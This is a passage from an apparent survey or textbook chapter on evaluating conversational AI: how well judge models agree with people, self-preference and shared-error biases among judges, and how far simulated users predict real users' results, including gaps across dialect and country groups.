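SOTOPIA's judge scores each character on seven dimensions after the conversation ends. In 2023, Zhou and colleagues tested GPT-4 as the judge on 200 conversations. Several crowdworkers also scored each character, and the researchers averaged their scores. The last two columns give the correlation between GPT-4's scores and these averages, first for characters played by models and then for characters played by people.

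| Dimension | Range | What it measures | Models | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal completion | 0 to 10 | How far the character reached its goal | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| Financial and material benefits | −5 to 5 | What the character gained or lost | 0.62 | 0.34 |
| Relationship | −5 to 5 | Whether the relationship got better or worse | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Believability | 0 to 10 | Natural behaviour that fits the profile | 0.45 | 0.27 |
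| Social rules | −10 to 0 | Whether the character broke laws or norms | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| Knowledge | 0 to 10 | New and important information gained | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Secret | −10 to 0 | Whether the character kept its secrets | 0.22 | – |

A character can only lose marks for secrets and social rules, because Zhou and colleagues treat discretion and lawful behaviour as the minimum.

GPT-4 was a fair substitute for human judges on goals but a poor one on secrets. This may be partly because there were few leaks to detect. GPT-4 gave the four tested models average scores between −0.07 and −0.14 for secrets, on a scale that goes down to −10, and a correlation is hard to find when scores barely vary. But GPT-4 was also more likely to score too high than too low, especially on secrets and social rules, so it probably missed some leaks.

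The crowdworkers agreed moderately with one another, with a Randolph's kappa of 0.503. This version of kappa assumes that random raters would use every answer equally often. Averaging several people's marks reduces the noise but doesn't remove it, so no judge could have matched those marks perfectly.

### How newer judges compare with people

GPT-4 is long out of date, and current judges do better on many tests of this kind. In *Conversation Is a Two-Body Problem*, five experts and two judge models assessed 140 performances by spoken-dialogue models. Claude Opus 5 agreed with the experts' majority verdict 89.3 per cent of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 agreed 85.0 per cent of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 77 to 88 per cent of the time.

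This doesn't make Opus 5 better than an expert, because a majority is easier to agree with than an individual. Suppose each expert answers a yes-or-no question correctly 90 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. Two experts will agree 82 per cent of the time. A judge that is also right 90 per cent of the time will agree with the majority of five experts 89 per cent of the time. (The judges also read the text while the experts listened to the audio, and in a few conversations the two differed.)

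In the complaints study, three people scored how the agent treated the customer, how it handled the process and how fair the outcome was. Their scores correlated with one another at 0.77 to 0.83 on average, and GPT-5's scores correlated with theirs at 0.79 to 0.83. *DialFork* (2026), a benchmark for conversational agents, also found that its judge agreed with annotators about as well as they agreed with one another. That comparison used only 25 conversations, and on one question the interval for agreement among the annotators ran from 0.28 to 0.86.

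Judge models agree less with people when the question is broad. In *Dialogue SWE-Bench* (2026), which tests coding agents that talk to a simulated user, people and a judge model rated 360 conversations. Their instance-level agreement, on each conversation, had a kappa of 0.70 for naturalness but 0.51 for coherence, which depends on the logic of the whole conversation. System-level agreement, on which system is better overall, was higher. Where people's ratings clearly separated two systems, the judge ranked them in the same order every time for naturalness and 84.3 per cent of the time for coherence.

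Four judges from different companies disagreed more in *Conversation Coach* (2026), a study of a voice system for practising difficult conversations at work. The judges compared two versions of the system and rated the gap on each quality as marginal, moderate or substantial. Their agreement on these ratings, measured by kappa, was only 0.41.

A judge can have a low kappa even when it usually gives the same marks as people. In *ES-MemEval* (2026), a test of emotional support, a judge gave exactly the same mark as people 70 per cent of the time for one system and 86.7 per cent for another. Kappa was 0.57 for the first system but only 0.19 for the second, mainly because people had given the second system high marks almost every time.

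Narrower questions can help a judge model agree with people. For *NC-Bench* (2026), a person and a judge model each sorted the same 60 replies by function, such as repeating or paraphrasing something for the user. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.75 on the exact category and 0.90 on whether the reply was acceptable. Only one person sorted the replies, so the study doesn't show how well two people would agree.

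### Gemini on long role-play

A judge's marks can correlate with people's overall but not on model-written text, which is the text that matters here. Lu and colleagues tested several judges against the 38 people who had rated the human-written and model-written answers in their negotiation exercise. Gemini 2.0 Flash did best. When it was given the scenario and the conversation but no examples, its marks for overall quality had a correlation of 0.519 with people's. The correlation was 0.632 on the human-written answers alone and −0.001 on the model-written ones.

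When two models role-play, every line is model-written, so the last figure is the relevant one. It shows almost no correlation between Gemini's ratings of the model's answers and people's ratings. Adding six rated examples, picked at random from the conversation, to the prompt raised the overall correlation to 0.659 and the correlation for model-written answers to about the same level. But this method requires human ratings, and examples from one negotiation may help less with a new one.

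Gemini also chose between the two versions of each answer, 50 times per pair and in random order. The share of times it picked the model's answer correlated at 0.656 with the share of people who did. With only 23 pairs, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.8.

### Training a model on the judge's scores

Judges become less trustworthy once developers use their scores for training. *SOTOPIA-π* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) measured this with three versions of Mistral-7B, a small model. One learned from conversations between copies of GPT-4, another from conversations between copies of itself, and the third from both kinds in turn. The researchers trained mainly on conversations that GPT-4 had scored highly for goal completion. GPT-4 and human raters then scored each version on the same 28 conversations from SOTOPIA's hardest scenarios.

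| Tested model | GPT-4's score | People's score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 5.89 | 5.25 | 0.64 |
| Mistral, untrained | 3.25 | 2.89 | 0.36 |
| Trained on its own conversations | 3.96 | 3.32 | 0.64 |
| Trained on GPT-4's conversations | 4.82 | 3.55 | 1.27 |
| Both | 5.71 | 4.29 | 1.42 |

GPT-4 scored the fully trained Mistral almost as high as GPT-4 itself, but people scored it nearly a full point lower than GPT-4. The correlation between GPT-4's and people's scores for individual conversations also fell, from 0.76 for the untrained model to 0.58 for the fully trained one.

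The training helped somewhat, since people's scores rose by 1.40 points, but GPT-4's rose by 2.46. The sample was only 28 conversations, and the human scores for GPT-4 and the fully trained Mistral weren't significantly different. In the table, training on GPT-4's conversations widened the gap between GPT-4's scores and people's much more than training on Mistral's own did, although the data was selected using GPT-4's scores both times. GPT-4 may therefore have inflated its scores for models that sounded like GPT-4.

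### Length and leniency

Judges can favour long answers, but the evidence from conversations is mixed. In the medical study, Ansari and colleagues compared conversations within the same scenario and controlled for which model had written them. They found that when a model's side of the conversation was twice as long, it ranked 1.7 to 3.0 places better out of eight. By contrast, Ng and colleagues found that GPT-5, as the judge, gave scores about 0.2 points lower on a five-point scale when the agent used twice as many words.

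The two studies measured length differently, which may explain the contradiction. Each model playing a doctor had the same number of turns, so more words meant longer messages. Conversations about complaints lasted as long as the customer stayed, so an agent that failed to solve the problem might use more words and also score low. Neither study shows that length itself changed the scores, because a longer consultation may cover more of what the patient needed to hear.

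Leniency is easier to deal with, because a lenient judge does little damage to a ranking if it scores every model. In the complaints study, GPT-5 averaged 3.64 as an agent when DeepSeek-V4-Pro was the judge and 4.48 when Qwen3-32B was, but both judges ranked it first. A statement like "the agent scored 4.5 out of 5" is therefore almost meaningless without the judge's name. A judge can also agree with people on order and still be lenient. Llama 3.3's scores had correlations of 0.76 to 0.79 with people's, but its marks for how agents treated customers were off by 0.70 points on average, twice GPT-5's error.

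### Do judges favour their own models?

To find out whether a judge favours its own model, it isn't enough to count how often it ranks that model first, since the model may deserve it. Ansari and colleagues kept the conversation fixed and changed the judge:

self-preference = average rank from the other judges − rank from the model's own judge

A rank of 1 is best. If seven other judges rank a conversation 4.6 on average and the model's own judge ranks it 4, self-preference is +0.6 places.

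Eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen each played the doctor in 200 scenarios and then judged all eight. A Mistral model always played the patient. Average self-preference was between 0.53 and 0.62 places, depending on how much of the conversation the judges saw. When they saw all eight messages, self-preference for individual models ranged from 0.11 places for Qwen3.8 27B, which could be chance, to 1.20 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

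Claude Opus 5 and Qwen3.5 122B showed similar self-preference, at 0.47 and 0.41 places, but simple win rates would have shown a large difference between them. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own conversations above 88 per cent of competing ones, while Qwen3.5 122B ranked its own above only 30 per cent.

Hiding the models' names doesn't stop judges from preferring their own answers. Ansari and colleagues tested this on single answers to doctors' questions, where self-preference was stronger. It was 1.24 places with the names hidden and 1.15 with them shown, so the judges were probably responding to style or to ideas about what makes a good answer. Removing the rubric also made little difference. The study's main gap is that the other judges are models too and the physicians' review was still incomplete, so when judges disagree about their own work, the study can't establish which judges are right.

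Ng and colleagues adjusted for each judge's leniency and found the same tendency in all four of their judges, ranging from 0.09 standard deviations for GPT-5 to 0.27 for Llama 3.3. The tendency didn't extend to every related model, since GPT-5 scored GPT-4o mini slightly lower than the other judges did.

Other studies have looked for self-preference and found none. In *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026), a test of how well models follow long conversations, models scored 0.4 percentage points higher with judges from their own family, a difference well within chance. One judge, Qwen 3.6, scored one model from its family higher than expected and another lower. *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (2026) compared GPT-4o's scores with people's on 70 emotionally sensitive conversations, and GPT-4o didn't overrate itself more than it overrated other models.

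The type of question may account for some of this. Hy-MultiTurn's judges agreed on 94 per cent of their decisions, which leaves little room for preference, whereas ranking eight consultations leaves plenty. But Ansari and colleagues cite earlier work that found self-preference even with yes-or-no criteria, so precise questions won't necessarily remove it. A bias of half a place could easily reverse the order of two closely ranked models, but not of two that are far apart. An evaluator can avoid most of the bias by choosing a judge from a company with no model in the test, or by leaving out each judge's marks for models in its own family.

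### When models share their mistakes

Using a different company's judge doesn't help if all the models have learned the same mistake. Suppose the letting agent gives Priya unsafe advice about restarting her boiler. If the partner model learned the same advice from the same websites, Priya thanks the agent. If the judge and a second judge from another company learned it too, both give the agent full marks. The evaluator may then take Priya's thanks and the matching scores as evidence that the scores are valid.

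Shared mistakes make two judges agree more often without making them more accurate. Suppose two judges each get 85 per cent of conversations right. If their mistakes are independent, they agree 74.5 per cent of the time. If they make exactly the same mistakes, they always agree, but they still get 15 per cent of conversations wrong.

For the same reason, adding judges helps less than it seems to. If the errors of every pair of judges have a correlation of ρ, then *n* judges are worth

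*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. At a correlation of 0.2, ten judges are worth 3.6 and a hundred are worth only 4.8. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measured this for ten open-weight judges, meaning models that anyone can download, and found that they were worth 3.51 independent ones. Even a unanimous vote carried no more evidence than that.

Using judges from different model families is a sensible precaution, but it doesn't reliably reduce shared errors. On one of the study's datasets, judges from the same family shared more errors than judges from different families, and on another they shared slightly fewer. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with a cheaper kind of judge from other vendors. The two kinds still made many of the same errors, and judges agreed with one another more than with the human labels. Both studies used written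 answers or other texts rather than role-play, where the partner model is another possible source of shared error.

The effect varies between the tested models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that judges overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially ones from the same provider, because a judge marked a wrong answer as correct when it would have given that answer itself. Shared errors can therefore move a model up the ranking as well as raise all the models' scores.

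More automatic checking can't catch every mistake that models share. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) estimates error by counting contradictions in models' answers, without needing to know the correct ones. But this method misses mistakes that several models make consistently, because their answers don't contradict each other.

The standard has to come from someone or something outside the group of models. SOTOPIA shows why, because GPT-4 generated the characters, helped to write the scenarios, played some of the characters and marked the conversations. It also came first for goal completion with 7.62 out of 10, ahead of GPT-3.5 with 6.45. Zhou and colleagues also had people rate the models and saw a similar trend, which is much better evidence for the ranking than a second judge model would have been. A heating engineer could check the advice about Priya's boiler.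 A fixed rule also helps, as long as a person has confirmed that it is correct.

### Judging for a particular person

A judge that matches the average rater may still be wrong about an individual. For example, some people enjoy a slow, detailed story and others find it dull. *Beyond Borrowed Histories* (Zhu, Du and colleagues, 2026) introduces PALATE, a benchmark built around five people who chat with models that play fictional characters. The five rated their satisfaction at 5,133 points in their conversations. A model wrote a rubric for each person by comparing replies that person had liked with replies they hadn't. The researchers also trained a simulated user on each person's messages.

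The researchers tested the rubrics on conversations that hadn't been used to create them. They had the judge score pairs of replies that the person had rated differently, and counted how often it scored the preferred reply higher. Random guessing would be right half the time.

| Rubric | Without the user's next message | With the user's next message |
|---|---|---|
| General | 48.0% | 50.7% |
| Personal | 55.1% | 61.3% |

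The general rubric did no better than guessing. The personal rubrics did better, particularly when the judge could see the user's reaction in the next message. Even then, they were right 74 per cent of the time for one user and only 53 per cent for another.

PALATE then had the simulated users talk to 16 models. Qwen3-Max came first for one user and 13th for another. But the personal rubric for the first of these users was right only 54 per cent of the time, so that first place means little. The users' reactions were also simulated, and the five people never rated all 16 models themselves.

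In *PERSONAJUDGE*, He, Qi and colleagues (2026) tried to imitate individual raters instead of writing rubrics for them. Thirty-two trained annotators compared pairs of replies in conversations, choosing one reply or "neutral", then watched a replay of their screen and explained their decisions aloud. The researchers gave the judge model up to eight of a person's past decisions before it predicted a new one.

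Across all versions of the method, accuracy rose only from 45.2 to 48.0 per cent for judgements of harmlessness and from 49.6 to 51.0 per cent for helpfulness. The spoken explanations helped most, and the best recommended version gained 9.9 points on harmlessness. Records of where people clicked usually made the predictions worse. On average, the method did not significantly beat the much simpler approach of always guessing each person's most common answer. It was also least accurate for people who often disagreed with the majority, although an average score represents these people worst.

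## Whether the results hold for real users

A simulated tenant costs only a few cents, but it is useful only if real tenants would have led the evaluator to the same conclusion. This agreement between simulated and real results is called criterion validity, and it can mean three things. Simulated users may produce the same scores as real ones, such as a 60 per cent success rate. They may rank the tested models in the same order. Or they may expose the same failures, so that fixing the problems found in simulation also helps real customers.

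Any of these can hold without the others. Suppose three models play the letting agent, and an evaluator measures how often each books the right repair, first with real tenants and then with two versions of a simulated tenant.

| Agent | Real tenants | Simulated tenant, version 1 | Simulated tenant, version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 90% | 50% |
| B | 60% | 80% | 60% |
| C | 50% | 70% | 70% |

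Version 1 ranks the agents correctly, but every score is 20 points too high. A company that requires a 75 per cent success rate would release A and B, although neither reaches that rate with real tenants. Version 2 gets the average exactly right but ranks the agents in reverse order. Neither column shows why the agents fail. Agent B succeeds with 60 per cent of both real tenants and version 2's simulated tenants, but it might fail with the real ones because it never asks about children and with the simulated ones because it miscounts the days without heating.

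### Self-chat against conversations with people

The oldest evidence, from Ghandeharioun and colleagues, is about ranking. Their self-chat formula predicted people's ratings of 12 chatbots with a correlation above 0.7, based on 565 ratings. Six of the chatbots were trained on film scripts and six on Reddit. Average quality ratings ranged from 2.02 to 2.55 for the film-script chatbots and from 2.53 to 2.86 for the Reddit ones. A score that gave 1 to every Reddit chatbot and 0 to the rest would have had a correlation of 0.83 with people's ratings. A correlation above 0.7 therefore doesn't show that the formula did more than separate the two groups, though it may have.

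Li and colleagues compared seven chatbots from several research groups. Self-chat put six of them in the same order as conversations with people did. The exception was a chatbot from the company Hugging Face, which had won the automatic part of a 2018 competition. It came fourth when it talked to people and last when it talked to itself. Against one simple baseline, it won 55 per cent of comparisons based on conversations with people and 26 per cent of those based on self-chats. Kendall's correlation between the two rankings is still 0.71, because only three of the 21 pairs of chatbots changed order, but a developer who relied on self-chat would have seriously underrated the Hugging Face chatbot.

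Smith and colleagues also had raters compare chatbots using both kinds of conversation. The table gives the share of comparisons that the full BlenderBot won, first when the chatbots talked to people and then in self-chat.

| Opponent | Preference | Humanness | Interestingness |
|---|---|---|---|
| No minimum length | 77%, then 82% | 77%, then 83% | 85%, then 73% |
| Smaller version | 56%, then 55% | 61%, then 55% | 59%, then 57% |
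| Reddit only | 70%, then 66% | 54%, then 61% | 59%, then 64% |

Self-chat gave the same winner all nine times, but the size of the win differed by five percentage points on average, in either direction. The largest difference, 85 against 73 per cent, is probably not due to chance, since each figure is based on at least 191 ratings. Self-chat would have been good enough for choosing between these chatbots, but not for measuring how much more interesting the longer replies were.

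These studies asked the same question about both kinds of conversation, but a self-chat score can also leave out something that people care about. Sanders, Schwartz and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a Proper Evaluation of Automated Conversational Systems*, studied a chatbot that asks for donations to charity. One version planned each reply by writing two candidates, simulating two short continuations of each, and choosing the candidate that led to the better outcome. In earlier self-chats, planning had produced more positive conversations and a stronger apparent intention to donate.

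Sanders and colleagues then had 15 students talk to each version. The students found the planning version friendlier and slightly more confident, as self-chat had suggested, but they were less willing to use it again. Their answers to the questions about donating did not differ significantly between versions. The students were probably reluctant partly because planning took five to ten seconds per reply, a delay that has no effect in self-chat. Sanders and colleagues suspect that the planning version may also have been pushier. They cite a 2017 negotiation experiment in which goal-driven agents reached more agreements with other models, but bargained so hard with people that the people walked away more often.

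Their study is small, and with 19 questions, about one result should be significant by chance. But the general point doesn't depend on the study: a speaker that can't get bored or leave won't reveal that a chatbot is slow.

### SimulatorArena

The most thorough comparison of simulated and human ratings is SimulatorArena. Dou and colleagues recruited 107 crowdworkers to talk with nine models, in 450 conversations about mathematics problems and 459 about emails, stories or blog posts. The crowdworkers chose problems or topics that interested them, because random ones tend to produce shallow conversations. Before drafting a document, they answered at least six questions about what they wanted to say. After each conversation, they rated it from 1 to 10.

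GPT-4o then played each of these users in a new conversation, and a separate copy of GPT-4o rated the assistant. To compare the two sets of ratings, Dou and colleagues grouped the conversations by model and by either difficulty or type of document. Nine models and three levels of difficulty make 27 groups of about 17 conversations each, as do nine models and three types of document. The table gives Spearman's correlation between the groups' human and simulated ratings. The last column shows how well GPT-4o did when it only rated the real conversations.

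| Task | Basic simulated user | Simulated user with profile | GPT-4o rating real conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics tutoring | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| Document creation | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.89 |

Profiles helped on both tasks. In mathematics, the best profile covered only how the user interacts, such as how long their messages are and how often they ask for clarification. For documents, adding the user's preferences and writing style worked better. Even with a profile, replacing the real user with a simulated one lowered the correlation, especially for documents.

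*Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) tested specially trained simulated users as raters of the real SimulatorArena conversations. It reports that, at every model size, their ratings agreed with people's better than those of prompted models did. The simulated users didn't hold the conversations themselves, so this is evidence only about their judgement.

The figures with profiles may be too high because of the look-ahead bias that Tennenholtz and colleagues describe. GPT-4o wrote each profile from the same conversation that the simulated user then had to imitate. So if a real student kept asking for clarification after a bad explanation, the simulated student will ask for it even when the explanation is good.

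A new assistant has no earlier conversations from which to write profiles. When Dou and colleagues went on to compare 18 assistants, they used the same simulated users for all of them, with profiles from a fixed sample of the old conversations. Any help the profiles gave by carrying over an assistant's own past performance would mostly disappear in this comparison. Dou and colleagues also chose the best of ten ways to prompt the simulated user using the same conversations on which they report its correlation, which tends to inflate that correlation.

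For documents, the correlations also depend on which models were tested. People rated the models similarly, except for two versions of Phi-3, a small Microsoft model, which account for six of the 27 groups. If those six had the lowest ratings, a simulation that put them last and ordered the other 21 at random would have an average correlation of 0.52. The basic simulated user, at 0.55, did hardly better. The profile's 0.70 suggests some ability to rank the other seven models, but less than a correlation that high would usually indicate.

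The later comparison had the same problem. Of the 18 assistants, 17 received average ratings between 8.82 and 9.10 for their conversations about documents, and Phi-3 Medium received 5.57. The simulated users clearly recognised the weak assistant, but the human ratings give little reason to trust the order of the other 17.

Real users often disagree about the same assistant. There were 186 pairs of crowdworkers who worked on the same document topic with the same assistant. Their ratings of the conversation differed in 78.5 per cent of pairs, and by more than one point in 41.9 per cent. Among 34 such pairs in mathematics, 85.3 per cent gave different ratings, and in 35.3 per cent only one person reached the correct answer. A simulated user can't match both members of such a pair unless it is given information about how they differ, which is a good argument for writing user profiles from something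 other than the conversation itself.

### How much a correlation can tell us

A correlation of 0.7 based on nine models is compatible with almost any degree of agreement. The usual way to calculate an interval is to convert the correlation *r* to a scale on which its error is roughly the same everywhere:

z = ½ ln((1 + r) ÷ (1 − r))

For a correlation of 0.7, Fisher's *z* is 0.87. Its standard error is 1 ÷ √(*n* − 3), which is 0.41 for nine models. The 95 per cent interval for *z* is 0.87 plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or 0.07 to 1.67. Converted back to correlations, that is 0.07 to 0.93, so the simulation might rank models almost perfectly or be nearly useless.

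Using 27 groups instead of nine models narrows the interval to between 0.44 and 0.85, but only if the groups are independent, and they aren't because each model appears in three groups. If a simulated user happens to work badly with Mistral's model, the model's score will probably be lower at all three levels of difficulty. An evaluator therefore has nine examples, or slightly more, for judging whether the simulation would rank a new model correctly. Even 50 models would leave an interval from 0.52 to 0.82.

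The correlation can also be too low because the ratings are noisy. Psychologists use this approximation:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of human scores × reliability of simulated scores)

Reliability is the correlation we would expect between two sets of scores collected in the same way, on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose the models' true average ratings have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and individual ratings of any one model have a standard deviation of 2. With 17 ratings per model, the true averages have a variance of 0.25, and the noise in each measured average has a variance of 4 ÷ 17, or about 0.24. The reliability of the measured averages is then 0.25 ÷ (0.25 + 0.24), or about 0.52. If the simulated scores have a reliability of 0.9, the highest correlation we can expect between them and the measured averages is √(0.52 × 0.9), or about 0.68, even if the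 simulation is right about every model.

With 100 ratings per model, the cap rises to 0.88. An evaluator can estimate this cap by splitting the human ratings randomly in half, ranking the models with each half, and checking how well the two rankings agree. SimulatorArena's human averages are probably more reliable than those in the example, because GPT-4o's ratings of the same conversations correlated with them at 0.83 and 0.89. Noise in the human ratings is a reason not to dismiss a simulation over a middling correlation, but it isn't evidence that the simulation is valid.

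### A correct ranking with the wrong scores

*AutoSim* (Zerhoudi, Mitrovic and Granitzer, 2026) provides the clearest case of a simulation that ranks systems well and still misleads. Its simulated user asks search systems a series of questions, and each system responds with passages of text. The researchers ranked 12 systems by the simulated user's satisfaction with the passages and compared this ranking with one based on relevance judgements from NIST, the US standards agency. Those judgements came from assessors, not from people using the systems, so the comparison doesn't directly show whether real users would rank the systems the same way.

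| Test questions | Kendall's correlation, all 12 systems | Kendall's correlation, six closest systems |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.66 | 0.33 |
| 2024 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| 2025 | 0.91 | – |

A correlation of 0.91 means that about 63 of the 66 pairs were in the right order. Among the six systems closest in quality, the simulated user ordered about 14 of 15 pairs correctly on the 2024 questions but only 10 of 15 on the 2023 questions, which guessing could plausibly produce. Evaluators usually care most about close systems, because few people need a benchmark to tell a good system from a very bad one. In this case, the correlation for all 12 systems would not have shown that the close rankings were more trustworthy for 2024 than for 2023.

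The ranking also didn't depend on the simulated user's personality, since the model ranked the 2023 systems about as well without a persona. Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that the agreement with NIST came from the model's ability to judge whether a passage is relevant. A correct ranking is therefore weak evidence that the simulated user behaves like a person, because a model that judges relevance well might produce the same ranking however the simulated user behaves.

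The user's behaviour affected the level of the scores. Zerhoudi and colleagues ran a search with each real or simulated user's question and measured the results by nDCG, a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when relevant passages come near the top. On the 2024 questions, real users averaged 0.016, while an ordinary prompted model, which wrote much longer questions, averaged about 0.15. A company that tested with the prompted model and required a score of at least 0.05 would have released the system even though it was failing nearly all real users.

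The real users' questions found nothing relevant 86 per cent of the time. On those turns, the prompted model's questions found something relevant 57 per cent of the time. Telling the model to be brief didn't solve this, because nine-word questions still scored 0.087 too high. A model trained on real users' questions scored only 0.014 too high, which could be chance, and its questions found something relevant on 14 per cent of the turns where the real users' found nothing. The choice of simulated user didn't change the ranking, so an evaluator who checked only the ranking would have had no reason to prefer the trained model.

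On an easier set of 41 questions from 2023, none of the simulated users had a detectable bias. The prompted model's error appeared on questions that real users struggled with, where a company most needs the test to be accurate.

### The same agent with simulated and real customers

Seshadri and colleagues found the nine-point variation between simulated customers on τ-bench's 115 shop tasks, with GPT-4o as the agent. The agent succeeded 67.0 per cent of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer, 67.8 per cent with GPT-4o, 71.3 per cent with Kimi K2 Thinking and 75.9 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4.5. At most one of these can be the rate for real customers, and it may be none of them. Even if the four rates had agreed closely, they could all have been wrong, because simulated users can share errors just as judge models do. *Wrong Together* (2026) cites evidence that simulated users from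 several model families are too reluctant to disengage.

To bring in real customers, Seshadri and colleagues chose 18 tasks. They had run every task five times with GPT-4o in both roles and sorted the tasks by the number of successes, from none to five. They took three tasks from each of the six levels and gave every participant four of them. They then calculated a calibration error:

calibration error = Σ wᵢ × |humanᵢ − simulatedᵢ|

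humanᵢ is the agent's success rate with people at difficulty level *i*, simulatedᵢ is its success rate with simulated customers at that level, and wᵢ is the share of the human conversations at that level. The vertical bars mean an error counts the same in either direction.

With participants in the United States, the agent succeeded 45.2 per cent of the time, compared with 50.0 per cent in simulation. The calibration error was 15.1 points, much larger than this 4.8-point difference, because errors in opposite directions partly cancelled in the average. On tasks where every simulated attempt had failed, the agent succeeded with 30.8 per cent of people. On tasks with a simulated success rate of 60 per cent, it succeeded with only 39.0 per cent.

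Some of the first error probably comes from how the tasks were chosen. An agent that solves a task 30 per cent of the time will fail it five times in a row about 17 per cent of the time. If the evaluator picks the task because of those five failures, it will look easier on any later attempt, with people or with the same simulated customer. In a later run, with the simulated customer told to be less polite, 11 of the 18 tasks moved to a different level. The new instructions may be part of the reason, but the change shows how unstable the levels are. Luck of this kind can't as easily explain the drop from 60 to 39 per cent, since the average simulated success rate over all the shop tasks was higher than 60. Each level has only three tasks, though, so one unusual task could have a large effect.

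Zhou and colleagues also put people in the customer's place, and found that most of the ordinary simulated customers made the agent look better than it was. The two studies differ in several ways that could affect the size of the error.

| | Seshadri and colleagues | Zhou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | GPT-4o | GPT-5.2 |
| Tasks | 18 shop tasks, balanced by difficulty | All 165 shop and airline tasks |
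| Participants' role | A task, without a name or personality | A task and a person to play |
| Participants | United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria | United States |

On average, the error is in the same direction in both studies. The underestimate comes from tasks that Seshadri and colleagues picked because every simulated attempt had failed, and an average over all 165 tasks would not show it. The balanced sample is also harder than the full benchmark, so 45.2 per cent isn't an estimate of how GPT-4o would do with people on all of τ-bench.

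Each study tested only one agent, so neither can show whether simulated customers rank agents correctly. An error that is the same for every agent wouldn't change the ranking.

### Differences between groups of users

An average over all users can hide a group for whom the simulation works badly. Seshadri and colleagues recruited about 40 people for most of the groups in the table. In the United States, they compared white speakers of Standard American English with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE), a dialect with its own grammar and vocabulary.

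| Participants | Age | Agent's success rate | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 18–34 | 49.2% | 13.0 |
| | 35–54 | 52.2% | 11.3 |
| | 55 and over | 52.1% | 14.5 |
| US, AAVE | 18–34 | 41.0% | 18.9 |
| | 35–54 | 39.9% | 21.6 |
| | 55 and over | 33.4% | 20.5 |
| India | 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya | 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria | 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

Across all ages, the agent succeeded with 50.6 per cent of Standard American English speakers and 39.4 per cent of AAVE speakers. The odds of success were still about 1.8 times as high for Standard American English speakers after adjusting for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. The gap grew with age and reached almost 19 points among people aged 55 and over, although that comparison included only 22 AAVE speakers. Because the groups differ in race as well as dialect, we can't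 conclude from the study that the wording of the messages caused the gap.

The differences between countries were not statistically significant. Small differences in calibration error don't mean much either, because the measure counts every deviation as positive, so chance deviations can't cancel out. With 40 people doing four tasks each, the error would be around five points even if real and simulated customers did equally well at every level. The gap between 13.0 and 15.6 may be due to chance, but the one between 11.3 and 21.6 is harder to explain that way.

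At each level of difficulty, the simulated customers' single success rate served as the prediction for every group. An evaluator who saw only the simulation would not have known that the agent did worse with AAVE speakers. Seshadri and colleagues tried to fix this by giving the simulated customer a typical first name and a city, such as Ramesh from Mumbai. The calibration error fell by 7.9 points for Indian participants, barely changed for Nigerian participants, and rose by 8.6 points for Kenyan participants. Telling the simulated customer to be less polite reduced the error by 4.9 points for AAVE speakers but increased it by 2.4 points for speakers of Standard American English.

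Profiles with more detail than a name and a city might do better. But given the mixed results, an evaluator can't assume that a simulated Kenyan customer is closer to real Kenyan customers than a generic simulated one is. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) cites a separate finding that simulated customers make the differences between real groups look smaller than they are. A company with customers in several countries would need to check its simulated customers against some real ones from each country.

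### Whether simulation finds the same failures

Even when success rates match, the conversations can fail for different reasons. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people, matched for difficulty, and judged who was responsible for each failure.

| Who caused the failure | Simulated customers | People |
|---|---|---|
| The agent | 48.9% | 24.5% |
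| The customer | 40.0% | 62.2% |
| Both | 2.2% | 11.1% |
| Something else | 8.9% | 2.2% |

When the customers were people, they usually caused the failures themselves, often through a misunderstanding or an incomplete request. An agent might have prevented some of these failures by checking what the customer meant. A developer who read only the simulated failures would see fewer failures of this kind and more caused by the agent's mistakes. The types of mistake differed too. The agent left out or misstated information that the customer had asked for in 31.4 per cent of simulated conversations, compared with 12.2 to 23.6 per cent for the different groups of people. The developer could therefore spend time on that problem while real customers had trouble with something else.

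Simulated users may also be too competent. In *ChatBench* (2025), people answered test questions with help from a chatbot, and simulated users then did the same. The simulated users didn't reproduce people's mistakes, so their success rate was perfect on far too many questions. Training a simulated user on real conversations about 237 questions brought its success rates closer to people's on 159 new questions. The correlation between the two rose by 0.22 to 0.26, and the average gap fell by about a quarter.

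In medicine, a gap between test results and real use could hurt someone. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) asked 1,298 people in the UK to work out what might be wrong in a medical scenario and choose what to do about it. Some had help from GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and others used different sources. Models like these get nearly perfect marks in medical licensing exams, but Bean and colleagues concluded that people were better off with an online search or their own judgement.

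Tests with simulated patients did not predict how badly people would do, according to EMJ's summary of the study, *Why do AI Medical Assistants Fail in the Real World?*. One plausible reason is that simulated patients report their symptoms fully and take in the answer, which removes the hardest part of the task. A person may leave out the symptom that matters or not know which of several suggestions to follow.

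Simulation can still find behaviour that matters to people. In *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues (2025) looked for 14 behaviours that can make a model seem human, such as claiming to have a body or expressing empathy. Gemini 1.5 Pro played the user in 960 five-turn conversations with each of four models, asking questions like "What was your favourite thing to do as a child?" For most of the behaviours, more than half of the first appearances came after the first turn, so single-question tests would have missed them.

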